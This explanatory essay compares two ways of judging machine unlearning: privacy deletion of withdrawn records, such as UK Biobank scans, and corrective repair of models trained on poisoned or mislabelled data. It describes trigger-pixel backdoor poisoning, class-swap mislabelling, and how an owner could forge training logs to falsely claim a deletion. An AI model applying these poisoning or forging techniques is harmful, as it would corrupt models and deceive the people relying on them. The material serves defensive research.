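# Judging success when bad training data is removed, and when private data is deleted

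## Why training data is removed after a model is trained

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a machine-learning model after it has been trained. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most of the early work was motivated by privacy law. Someone with a right to have a record erased from a database may also want its influence removed from the models that a company or hospital trained on that database. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to cases where no one has requested a deletion, but some training records turn out to be wrong, through carelessness or sabotage, and the model has learned the errors. Both tasks start from a trained model and a list of records to remove, but in the second the list is often incomplete.

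### What training does with a record

To train an image classifier, developers start with a labelled dataset, a collection of pictures each paired with the answer the model should give, such as "cat" or "pneumonia". The model's answers depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, and repeats this with more batches, usually going through the whole dataset many times. Each record therefore affects the model through a series of small adjustments, and every later adjustment starts from the weights that the earlier ones produced.

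A model that fits its training set usually gives good answers on new pictures, which is what developers want. But a network can also fit a record that nothing else in the data supports. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" for that photograph if the record is in its training set, but would not otherwise. They measure this effect with the memorisation score from Feldman (2020), which is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the record its recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained on everything except that record.

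An experiment on heart scans shows how much the effect of removing a record can vary. Su, Liu and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Why patient data cannot be easily forgotten?*, trained a classifier to sort the scans of 90 patients into five diagnostic classes. They then retrained it 90 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and tested each new model on the omitted patient's scans. The original model made no errors on its training scans, but the retrained models' error rates on the omitted patient ranged from 0% to 100%. One patient's images were misclassified only about 1% of the time by the model trained without him, so his scans had added almost nothing that the other patients' scans did not supply. For another patient, the retrained model got every image wrong, which shows that the original model classified them correctly only because it had trained on his scans.

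Nobody knows how to find a record's contribution to the weights of a deep network and subtract it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Training is cumulative, so every update after the one that used the record implicitly depends on it. Training is also random. The program shuffles the batches, and two runs on identical data end in different weights. Many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, which makes it hard to tie any one setting to any one record. There is also no efficient way to measure how far a single record moved the weights. A developer can go back to a copy of the model from before the record was used, but only if they thought to save one.

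The remaining option is to discard the model and retrain from random weights without the records. Nobody disputes that this removes their influence, but it can be slow. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, point out that large models can take weeks to train and use a great deal of electricity, and a stream of deletion requests would mean retraining repeatedly. Sometimes retraining is impossible. Su and colleagues give the example of hospitals that train a model jointly while each keeps its own data, where a hospital that has since dropped out cannot contribute again. Even for small image networks on a single graphics card, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured about 50 minutes for retraining, compared with under 2 minutes for the fastest method that edits the existing weights.

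Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make deletion faster by planning for it. They split the data into shards, trained a separate model on each, combined the models' predictions by vote, and retrained only the model whose shard held the deleted record. On two simple tasks, this made deletion 4.63 and 2.45 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the much harder ImageNet collection, deletion was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points unless they started from a network already trained on other data.

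### A withdrawn scan and a wrong label

UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. The Ginart paper reports that one of its authors received an email from UK Biobank saying that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers could no longer use their data. Suppose a diagnostic model was trained on a heart scan from one of those participants. Deleting the scan file is easy. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, the company that runs its research platform began enforcing withdrawals on 1 April 2026, and research teams lose access to files that contain a withdrawn participant's data until they complete an update. The procedure covers files and databases but has no step for models that teams have already trained. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?*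 describes a similar limit. After a full withdrawal, the programme destroys the participant's data and samples, apart from some it must keep for purposes such as auditing, but it cannot remove them from some of the research that has already used them.

The withdrawn scan was accurate and probably useful, and Goel and colleagues observe that removing such records typically reduces a model's performance. It is removed because the patient wishes it or the law requires it. This kind of removal is called privacy deletion, and it is usually judged by comparison with a model retrained without the scan.

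The second case starts when a developer learns that some scans carry the wrong diagnosis. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays, came from software that read the written reports. In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) drew 2,000 training images from the collection and asked three radiologists to re-read 300 of them. Of 100 images picked at random, 20 had the wrong pneumonia label, and 16 of those showed sick patients marked as healthy. The 2,000 images had a higher proportion of pneumonia cases than the full collection, so Tang and colleagues caution against applying the 20% rate to the whole. When they ranked the images by how much each helped a pneumonia detector and dropped the least helpful, the detector improved.

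Here the developer wants the model to stop missing pneumonia, and no patient has made a request. Correcting the labels would be better than deleting the records, but correct labels are often unavailable, and even perfectly correcting the dataset doesn't change the existing model's weights. Goel and colleagues named this second job corrective unlearning, which means repairing a trained model harmed by bad data when its developers may have found only part of that data.

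### Three kinds of corruption

In most experiments on corrective unlearning, researchers corrupt some of the training data themselves so that they know exactly which records are bad. Three kinds of corruption recur, and *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) orders them by regularity, meaning how much the bad records have in common.

Trigger poisoning has the highest regularity. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives all of them the same wrong label. Goel and colleagues turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right of each chosen image, about three pixels in a 32-by-32 picture, and labeled it class zero whatever it showed. Because the white pixels always go with that label, the model learns to put new pictures with those pixels into class zero too. It behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so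 a developer who tested only ordinary images would not notice the problem. Goel and colleagues' poisoned model was right about 90% of the time on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes.

Class-swap mislabelling changes only the pictures' labels. The experimenter takes two classes, say cats and dogs, and gives half the pictures in each the other class's label. A cat picture is then as likely to be labelled "dog" as "cat", and the model starts to confuse the two on pictures it has never seen, while its performance on the other eight classes drops little. An attacker could cause this, but so could badly written instructions to the labellers, which is part of why researchers use the test. The errors are moderately regular, since the bad records share a pair of classes but no visible mark.

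Random mislabelling has the lowest regularity. Randomly chosen pictures get randomly chosen wrong labels, as might happen through data entry errors. The network has no pattern to learn, so it memorises the errors one by one, as with the cat and the chair. Schoepf and colleagues describe the harm as confined to the mislabelled examples.

That holds less well when errors are common or the task is delicate. In the chest X-ray study *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, researchers flipped labels at random in three datasets and measured how well the trained models distinguished sick patients from healthy ones on test images. With data from two Korean hospitals, where a radiologist had confirmed each diagnosis by CT scan, performance fell significantly once 2% of the labels were flipped. With two public datasets, performance did not fall significantly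 with up to 16% flipped. Physicians who re-read a sample of the public images estimated that 65% to 80% of the original labels were correct, so those datasets may already have had so many errors that adding more made little difference.

The affected domain is the set of inputs on which corrupted data makes a model go wrong. For trigger poisoning, it is every image with the trigger, and for a class swap, it is every image of the two classes. For random mislabelling, it is, at least initially, the mislabelled images.

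### Fifty thousand images, five hundred of them poisoned

Let D be the whole training set and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the trained model. The set C contains all the corrupted records, whether or not anyone has found them. The forget set F contains the records submitted for removal, which in corrective work are the corrupted records that someone has found. The identified fraction, α = |F| / |C|, is the share of corrupted records that are in F, where |F| and |C| are the numbers of records in each set.

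For example, a developer trains a model on 50,000 images, of which an attacker has poisoned 500 (1%, the proportion in the main poisoning experiments of Goel and colleagues). The developer finds 400 of the 500. So D has 50,000 members, C has 500, F has 400, and α is 0.8. The other 100 poisoned images are still in the training set, and the developer can't tell them from the clean ones.

A repair might be measured against either of two models, both trained from scratch. The retrain reference, written A(D \ F), where the backslash means "leaving out", is trained on the dataset D without the forget set F. The clean reference, written A(D \ C), is trained on D without any of the corrupted data C.

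| Model | Images in its training set | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original, A(D) | 50,000 | 500 |
| Retrain reference, A(D \ F) | 49,600 | 100 |
| Clean reference, A(D \ C) | 49,500 | 0 |

When the developer finds the last 100 images, F and C become the same set, so the two lower rows of the table become identical, and so do the two references. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same observation in their own terms. At any α below 1, the training sets differ only by the records that nobody found. The definitions don't guarantee that the two resulting models will behave alike. They might if the leftover records happened to do no harm, but only an experiment can show whether 100 poisoned images in 49,600 do harm.

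The developer can train the retrain reference, though this takes the compute of another training run. The developer can't train the clean reference while α is below 1, because that requires knowing every image to leave out. Only an experimenter who planted the poison knows all of them.

Both references are also, strictly, families of models. Training is random, so running A(D \ F) twice gives two different sets of weights, and comparing a model with the retrained model means comparing it with the range of models that such runs produce. The sets are simpler for the withdrawn heart scan. F is that patient's scans, there is no C, and F is fully known from the start because the patient's name is on the files.

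### Why developers find only part of it

Web-scale datasets are too large for anyone to read, so a practical approach, and the one Goel and colleagues have in mind, is to check a random sample carefully. If the developer inspects 5,000 of the 50,000 images and recognises every poisoned one among them, she should find about 50 of the 500, which makes α, the identified fraction, 0.1. To reach 0.8 she would have to inspect about 40,000. With a random audit, α is roughly the fraction of the dataset inspected, and it is lower if the auditors miss poisoned images, as they may well do when the only sign is three white pixels in a corner. In medicine the inspection takes specialists, and Tang and colleagues needed three radiologists for 300 images. A random audit does at least give a fair sample of the bad data.

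Targeted searches find more labelling errors than random checks for the same effort, but each method misses some. In Tang and colleagues' ranking, 65 of the 100 lowest-ranked images were mislabelled, compared with 20 of 100 random ones. But 22 of the 100 highest-ranked images were also mislabelled, and a developer working up from the bottom would have reached those last. Another method is to check the cases where a model disagrees with the recorded label. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, graders did this for an eye-screening programme and overturned 560 of 880 positive labels and 140 of 2,710 negative ones. This method cannot find an error that the model has learned to repeat, because the model and the label agree.

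Sometimes developers learn from an outside tip-off that one data source was compromised. F is then the data from that source, which may look very different from the bad records in sources nobody has reported. Any of these searches can also flag good records by mistake. Goel and colleagues leave this problem for later work, and the definition of α above assumes that everything in F is corrupt.

Developers who repair a model have usually found only some of the data that harmed it, so α is below 1. Outside an experiment, they don't know its value because they don't know the size of C. What must the repaired model match or achieve to count as a success, and does the same standard apply when a scan is withdrawn?

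## The privacy view: match a model retrained without the deleted records

When a patient withdraws a heart scan, researchers usually compare the hospital's model with the retrain reference, A(D \ F), to see whether it behaves as if the hospital had trained it without that scan. This standard suits privacy deletion well, largely because of how deletion requests arise.

### A request that names its own records

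*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right to obtain from an organisation "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the grounds, which include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. None of them requires the record to be wrong or to have made a model worse.

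The forget set is therefore complete as soon as the request arrives. Nobody has to search the training set for similar scans from other patients, because those patients have not requested deletion and the model may keep what it learned from their scans.

Article 17 does not mention trained models, so whether the duty to erase covers them is less clear. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) point to a 2021 action by the US Federal Trade Commission as a sign that it does. They also quote 2020 draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which warned that erasure might be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

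These readings come from a concern that models leak private data. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, describe an attack on LibraryThing, a book recommendation site. The attackers watched how the recommendations changed and inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. In another attack, researchers used a dosing model for the blood thinner warfarin and some demographic information to infer patients' genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Deleting the original file would not stop either attack.

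Retraining the model without the patient's files would solve the problem, but it takes a lot of computing. Researchers look for a procedure that takes less computing and produces a model nobody can distinguish from the retrained one, so they need to define "cannot distinguish".

### What (ε, δ)-unlearning requires

Let U be the unlearning algorithm. It takes the trained model A(D), the forget set F and the dataset D, and returns an edited model, U(A(D), F, D). Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use a definition modelled on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. The algorithm U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

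Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ F) ∈ R] + δ.

Here Pr means probability, and ∈ means "is in". R can be any collection of models, for example all those that diagnose the withdrawn patient with heart failure. In the first line, the first probability is the chance that a retraining run produces a model in R, and the probability on the right is the chance that the unlearning algorithm does. Together, the two lines keep either chance from being much larger than the other.

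*Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes ε as a multiplicative error margin and δ as an additive one. The two chances may differ by a factor of up to e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Suppose 10% of retraining runs give a model that diagnoses this patient with heart failure, and δ is zero. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and between 9% and 11% of the edited models must give that diagnosis. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.7 and the range widens to roughly 4% to 27%. If ε is 5, the factor is 148 and the share could be anywhere from under 0.1% to over 99%.

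The additive margin δ matters most for rare outcomes. If δ is zero, the unlearning algorithm must never produce a model that retraining could not produce. A small positive δ allows such a model occasionally. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is called exact unlearning. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues note that the only known way to achieve this for deep networks is to retrain the model or parts of it.

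The definition compares distributions because A and U both involve chance. If the test required a match with one particular retrained model, even a hospital that discarded its model and retrained would fail. Cao and Yang recognized this problem in 2015 and counted unlearning as complete if the result was consistent with any one of the possible retrained systems. The later definition also accounts for how likely each result is.

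The definition above covers a single dataset and a single forget set, which was enough for the competition that Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues were reporting on. In their 2026 paper on terminology, Triantafillou and colleagues give a stricter version, in which the inequalities hold for every dataset and every forget set. A hospital would want the stricter version, since it cannot foresee who will withdraw. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) loosens the definition by letting the comparison model come from any procedure that never sees the forget set, even if it isn't the original training procedure.

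### What the standard does not ask

A model can meet this standard and still diagnose the withdrawn patient correctly. In Su and colleagues' heart-scan experiment, the model trained without one patient's images still classified nearly all of them correctly. If that patient withdrew, a properly edited model should do the same. An edited model that failed on his images would be suspicious, because hardly any retrained model would.

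For this reason, accuracy on the forget set is a poor test of deletion. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes some cases. If the deletion request covers a whole class of pictures, a retrained model will fail on them. If it covers random clean pictures, the retrained model should do about as well on them as before. If it covers pictures that the original model got wrong, nobody can predict how the retrained model will do. Deletion should remove only the knowledge that the model had because it trained on those records.

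The standard also sets no minimum accuracy. If the withdrawn scans were the hospital's only examples of a rare condition, the retrained model will miss that condition, and the edited model should miss it too. Under the looser version, which allows a free choice of comparison procedure, an algorithm that discards the model and returns random weights passes perfectly, because another procedure could produce the same random weights without ever seeing the forget set. In practice, researchers therefore measure usefulness separately. The competition organisers multiplied each entry's forgetting score by two ratios, its accuracy on the remaining data and on test data, each divided by the retrained model's accuracy. They also cut off any entry that took longer than about a fifth of the time needed to retrain.

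Much of the standard's appeal is that a developer can state it without saying what harm a record could do, which would be hard because a patient may not know who will one day want to learn about him. She doesn't need correct labels, because the standard compares the model's behaviour with another model's. She doesn't have to choose test inputs either, because R ranges over every set of models. A small ε limits what anyone could learn from any test of the finished model, including tests that no one has thought of yet, whereas a standard based on a list of harmful behaviours would cover only the behaviours on the list.

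### Proofs, and what they depend on

Sometimes a developer can prove that an algorithm meets the definition. Marchant and colleagues describe one such algorithm, a 2020 method by Guo and colleagues for linear models, which are simple enough to make the mathematics tractable. During training, the method adds a random term to the quantity being minimised, so the final weights carry some noise. To delete a record, it adjusts the weights once, moving them approximately to where retraining would have put them. The (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as the accumulated error is small enough for the noise to hide it. The method tracks an upper bound on that error and retrains from scratch once the bound passes a threshold. The adjustment is about a thousand times faster than retraining.

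Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this fallback by submitting specially designed records and then asking for their deletion, which pushes the error bound over the threshold and forces the organisation to retrain. The guarantee of indistinguishability still holds, but the organisation loses the savings in computation that made the method worthwhile.

Proving that a method meets this definition is harder for deep networks. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), proofs exist for convex models, where the loss has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, and for other models if developers alter the training process or make special assumptions about it. Most researchers instead test by experiment whether a method meets the definition. Koloskova and colleagues' method is one of the few with a proof for ordinary networks. It repeatedly trains on the remaining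 data while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of zero and adding random noise, then finishes with normal training. The limit on the weights restricts how far the original model can be from one that never saw the deleted record, and the noise gradually hides the difference.

A method's guarantee applies only when the assumptions of its proof hold. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) took a method whose proof assumes a convex loss and tested it on a network with a non-convex loss. With a randomly chosen forget set, they found with 95% confidence that the method's true ε was above 142. This was their worst result for any method on that dataset, including methods with no claimed guarantee.

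### Membership inference as the practical test

Nobody can check every possible set R without a proof, so researchers instead play the part of an attacker who is given a model and has to guess whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. The attacker can mistake an unlearned model for a retrained one, or the reverse. If ε and δ are small, no attacker can keep both error rates low, even with unlimited computing power. A successful attack therefore gives an estimate of ε. With δ at zero and both error rates at 10%, the estimate is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2. If both error rates are 50%, the estimate is zero.

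The competition, held in 2023 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied this to a model that guesses people's ages from photographs of their faces. Nearly 1,200 teams wrote algorithms to delete some of those people's data from the model. To score an algorithm, the organisers compared many unlearned models with many retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, they recorded how confident every model was in the correct answer, then looked for the cut-off that best separated the two groups. They also tried pairs of cut-offs, because some algorithms produced models with suspiciously similar confidence values. They kept the strongest of these attacks for each photograph, reasoning that a weak attack's failure is little evidence that the data was deleted.

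This is closely related to membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training set. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a simple version that relies on a model usually having a lower loss on records it was trained on. The attacker picks a threshold and guesses "member" whenever the loss is at or below it. After exact deletion, the test should flag deleted records exactly as often as records that were never in the training set. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that simple tests of this kind often lack the statistical power to catch bad deletions, while stronger ones can require training hundreds of extra models.

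Sarmasarkar and colleagues built one of the stronger tests. They set aside 4,500 pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, as candidates for deletion. In each run they included a random half of the candidates in the training set, then used the algorithm to delete them. They kept the other half out of training. The auditor examined the final model and guessed which candidates had been in the training set. If the guesses were more accurate than some value of ε would allow, the auditor could rule out that value.

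The common methods without proofs did badly. One simply continues training on the remaining data, hoping the model will forget the rest, and its ε was at least 81.5. Another first raises the loss on the deleted records, and its ε was at least 79.5. At these values, e^ε has more than 30 digits, which is effectively no guarantee. The second method did much better on a model trained on Shakespeare's text, with a lower bound of only 0.17, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

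Koloskova and colleagues' method passed on CIFAR-100 with a bound of about zero. But the bound stayed there even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the method's target ε to 100,000, a value too large for the proof to give a useful guarantee. They acknowledge that slack in the auditor may explain some of the gap between the bound and the target. A bad score is therefore strong evidence that deletion failed, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it worked.

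### Why the finished model cannot prove a deletion

The simple loss test needs only the finished model, but the stronger tests described above need many runs of the training and unlearning procedures. A patient who wants to know whether a hospital deleted his scan can inspect at most one finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of that model can settle the question.

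Each training update depends on the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average effect. Suppose a hospital kept a log of every batch and every intermediate set of weights. For each batch that contained the withdrawn scan, it could look for a substitute batch without the scan that would have produced nearly the same update. With these substitutions, the log would still be consistent with every set of weights. The hospital could then present it as evidence that the model had never trained on the scan, even though the weights had not changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it is possible for standard models and datasets.

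If the same weights can come from datasets with and without the scan, nobody can verify from the weights that the model has forgotten it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that owners can make checkable claims only about which algorithm they ran. This applies to certified methods too, since a proof about one algorithm doesn't help if the owner ran another. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the owner supplies a cryptographic proof that a given program ran. The argument mainly concerns owners with a reason to cheat. It weakens the (ε, δ) definition, which was always about procedures, less than it weakens earlier work that measured the distance between two sets of weights.

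Some researchers who accept the goal of privacy deletion think the retraining definition is the wrong way to express it. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) gives a simple example in which protection against the most knowledgeable possible attacker seems excessive, and proposes a definition based on the state of the system after deletion. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions tied to a retrained model are "generally not auditable" because the retrained model is usually unknown. It replaces them with a statistical condition on the model's outputs that can be checked directly.

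### How the standard came to cover bad data

Cao and Yang treated privacy and bad data together. They gave three reasons why a system might have to forget something. These were privacy, security, since attackers can plant bad examples in the training data, and usability. Their example of usability was a colleague who lent his laptop to a friend and then kept getting news about a television show the friend had searched for. They judged forgetting in all three cases by the same two criteria, completeness and speed.

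Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained system make the same prediction. Cao and Yang state that the predictions need not be correct, so completeness does not fall when both systems make the same mistake.

Cao and Yang tested this on a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript programs that counts how often each program feature occurs in malicious and harmless training examples. They polluted 10% of the training set with malicious programs containing five features that no harmless program had. The detector came to rely on these features and gave less weight to the real signs of malice, and the share of malicious programs it caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. They then subtracted the polluted programs from the saved counts and recalculated the model, which gives exactly the same result as retraining. Detection returned to 93.1%.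 Retraining took more than a day, while subtracting one program took less than a second.

The experiment succeeded by both standards because Cao and Yang had planted the pollution and could remove all of it, so the model retrained without the deleted records was also the clean model. They write that the system must forget polluted data "once the polluted data is identified", and they leave identifying it to others. If they had removed only some of the polluted programs, completeness would still have been 100%, whatever the effect on detection.

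Later work often kept the assumption. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning algorithms all of the poisoned samples as the forget set, and defined the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. A retrained model is the right reference in that setting, and they used the poison as a demanding test of deletion. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues begin their competition report with two problems, privacy violations and predictions spoiled by incorrect data, and describe retraining without the offending records as the straightforward fix for both.

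By 2018, Cao and Yang had turned to the missing step, finding the polluted examples. *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) presents KARMA, a system for administrators who cannot inspect millions of training examples by hand. KARMA starts with errors that users have reported, removes different groups of training examples to see which removals correct the errors, and gives the suspect group to the administrator to inspect. On spam and malware detectors, it found a median of 99.2% of the polluted examples.

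Cao and colleagues wrote that the polluted examples KARMA missed may do little harm if they cause no errors that users notice. For these examples, they did not ask what a retrained model would do. They measured the repair by accuracy on separate data, where the repaired detectors came within 1% of detectors that had never been polluted.

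## The corrective view: restore clean behaviour from partial knowledge

Cao and colleagues scored KARMA's repairs by accuracy but did not present this as a rival to matching a retrained model. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues came closer to proposing a rival in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023). They claim to be the first to argue that what "forgetting" means depends on why a developer removes the data, and they scored forgetting differently for bias, confusion caused by wrong labels, and privacy.

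### Separate scores for bias, confusion and privacy

When the goal is to remove bias, the best edited model is the one with the highest forget error that loses no accuracy elsewhere. Forget error is the share of removed records for which the model does not give the recorded label. The aim is a high error because the labels are taken to express unwanted behaviour, which the model should never produce. The experiments used ordinary pictures in place of biased ones, for example 100 pictures from a single class of CIFAR-10. A model retrained without those 100 would probably still recognise many of them, because it would have seen thousands of others from the same class. Retraining therefore need not give the best score.

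For confusion, Kurmanji and colleagues used a tiny training set with five classes of 100 pictures each, and swapped the labels of 50 pictures in one class with 50 in another. Using the true labels, they counted all the wrong answers on pictures from those two classes, and separately the answers that mistook one of the two classes for the other. Their editing method, SCRUB, starts from a copy of the trained model, pushes its answers on the removed records away from the original's, and keeps its answers on the other records close to the original's. The original model got 56% of the test pictures from the two classes wrong, the retrained model 24% and the SCRUB model 19%. On a second network design SCRUB did worse than retraining, with 26% against 19%. SCRUB's five-point advantage on the first design counts as a better repair here, though it would count as a discrepancy if the aim were to match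 the retrained model. With only three runs per figure, the gap could be chance.

For privacy, the forget error should match the retrained model's, because unusually poor answers on a record can reveal that someone had it deleted. SCRUB pushes the model strongly away from its original answers, which helps the bias score but harms privacy. After SCRUB removed 100 pictures from one class, an attacker trying to tell them from pictures the model had never seen was right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for the retrained model and 50% for guessing. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the model after every pass through the data, then went back to the copy whose forget error was closest to the final model's error on comparable unseen pictures. This reduced the attacker's accuracy to 59%.

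So one edit can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Kurmanji and colleagues also cite objections to using a retrained model as the target. One is the forging result of Thudi and colleagues. Another comes from a 2022 paper by Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru, who pointed out that retraining with different settings can produce different models, so a method might score worse for missing one particular target. These objections are about whether matching a retrained model is good evidence of forgetting, not about whether the retrained model itself behaves badly.

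In their confusion experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues put "all and only" the mislabelled pictures in the forget set, so the identified fraction α was 1 and the retrain reference was also the clean reference. They object to retraining because it takes too long.

### Three differences from privacy deletion

Goel and colleagues credit this work with the idea that different applications need different methods, but they drop its assumption that the developer has the full list. In their setting, she has already trained a model when an audit or a tip-off shows that some of the data was corrupt. An adversary may have changed the inputs, the labels or both in ways she does not know, and her only evidence is the bad records she has found. They set aside other clues, such as the user complaints that KARMA starts from. She wants the model to give correct answers on the affected domain without getting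 worse elsewhere. They argue that her task differs from a hospital's deletion of a withdrawn scan in its goal, its reference and its constraints.

Deleting a withdrawn scan usually reduces accuracy somewhat, which the hospital accepts to protect privacy. Removing the influence of a wrongly labelled scan should instead improve the model on the affected domain, because the model learned something false from it. Goel and colleagues suggest that accuracy elsewhere may rise too, because the model may learn better internal representations. Some methods designed for privacy push the model towards random answers on the removed records. Random answers are still poor if the developer is repairing a pneumonia detector that classifies sick patients as healthy, because she wants it to detect their pneumonia.

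This goal requires more knowledge than the privacy standard does, because someone has to know which inputs the corruption affects and what the correct answers are. Goel and colleagues concede that the affected inputs can be hard to identify, for example when an attacker hides the targeted inputs or tries to lower accuracy on everything. They also list as an open question whether algorithms can offer guarantees about accuracy, as some privacy methods do about indistinguishability.

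The two standards conflict over the reference. A withdrawal request names every record that must go, but a developer who has found 400 of 500 poisoned images would retrain on data that still contains the other 100. The retrained model would learn from them again, as would a model produced by any faster method that imitates retraining or continues training on the remaining data. The sharding scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues has the same problem. It would retrain the models whose shards contained the found images, but leave the missed images in every shard that had them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise describes the naively retrained model as no longer the gold standard, because unknown corrupted records may remain.

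The harm from missed records depends on their regularity. Schoepf and colleagues explain that a few missed triggered images can teach a model the trigger again, whereas the harm from missed random label errors is confined to the mislabelled records. The difference in reference is therefore a strong objection for trigger poisoning and a much weaker one for random label errors, even at the same α.

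The constraints are looser for bad data. Nobody is harmed if an outsider can work out that a poisoned picture was once in the training set, so a corrective method doesn't need to pass a membership inference test or satisfy the (ε, δ) definition. Goel and colleagues add that meeting such guarantees lowers accuracy, partly because the proofs tend to underestimate how much privacy a method gives. A developer repairing a model can avoid that loss. She can also keep the bad records to study, and perhaps use the repaired model to suggest correct labels for them. But a mislabelled X-ray still belongs to a patient, and if that patient withdraws, the hospital must also meet the privacy standard for that record.

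Of the three differences, the missed records count most against retraining, because only they allow a model to match the retrained model perfectly and still fail. If the developer had found every bad record, retraining would still improve the model on the affected domain, and it would be an acceptable, if slow, repair even though nobody had asked for secrecy.

### From a computing problem to a statistical one

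Goel and colleagues call privacy deletion essentially a computational problem. A hospital with unlimited computing power could retrain after each request. That power would not help the developer with 100 undiscovered poisoned images, because she would include them every time she retrained on her remaining 49,600 images. Her problem is statistical, because she has to infer something about all the corrupted data from a sample of it.

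One approach is to use the bad records already found to train a detector for the others. Goel and colleagues say that whether this can work depends mainly on how many bad records the developer has, how many numbers describe each record, and how complicated the rule is that separates bad records from good ones. Detection should be easy with many examples, few numbers and a simple rule, but they argue that realistic cases have few examples, many numbers and a complicated rule. They compare 500 identified images with the 3,072 numbers that describe each CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). In their main poisoning experiment, 500 is the whole poisoned set, so a developer who had found a tenth of it would have 50.

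They support the argument with a standard result from learning theory, which gives a minimum error that no learning method can be sure of beating. The result measures the complexity of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that rules in the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. In one simple family for pictures, each rule multiplies the picture's 3,072 numbers by weights, adds up the results, and calls the picture poisoned if the total passes a threshold. Mohri's lecture slides, *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, give the VC dimension of such rules as one more than the number of inputs, so here it is 3,073.

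Let d be the VC dimension and m the number of labelled examples. The theorem in the slides holds for any learning method. For each one there is some distribution of data, and some true rule in the family, such that with probability at least 1/100 the learned rule's error rate is above

(d − 1) / (32m).

The proof constructs a hard case in which one record has most of the probability and the rest is spread thinly over d − 1 others, so a small sample is likely to miss at least half of those. The family contains a rule for every possible labelling of these records, so the labels in the sample don't help predict the labels outside it. On the missing records, no method does better than guessing at random.

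For the picture rules and 1,000 examples, the formula gives 3,072/32,000, or 9.6%. The construction needs at least 768 examples here. For 500 examples, a companion theorem, which covers samples no larger than half the VC dimension, shows that in the worst case the error rate is above 12.5% with probability at least 1/7. Errors of this size would make a detector nearly useless for finding 100 poisoned images among 49,600. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the clean images, almost 5,000 of them would be mixed in with the poisoned ones.

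But this worst-case result proves only that some hard case exists, and poisoned photographs may be much easier. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, a rule that checked about three pixels in one corner would find every poisoned image, and a developer who suspected a fixed mark could search a much smaller family of rules. The comparison of 500 with 3,072 also leaves out the clean images that an auditor has confirmed. A developer who inspects 5,000 images to find 50 poisoned ones has 5,000 labelled examples, and the formula then gives 1.9%. Goel and colleagues write only that detecting the rest "may well be impossible" when the identified set is small, the data has many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect. An attacker has reason to create those conditions, since he wants the trigger to go unnoticed.

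### Why not find the rest?

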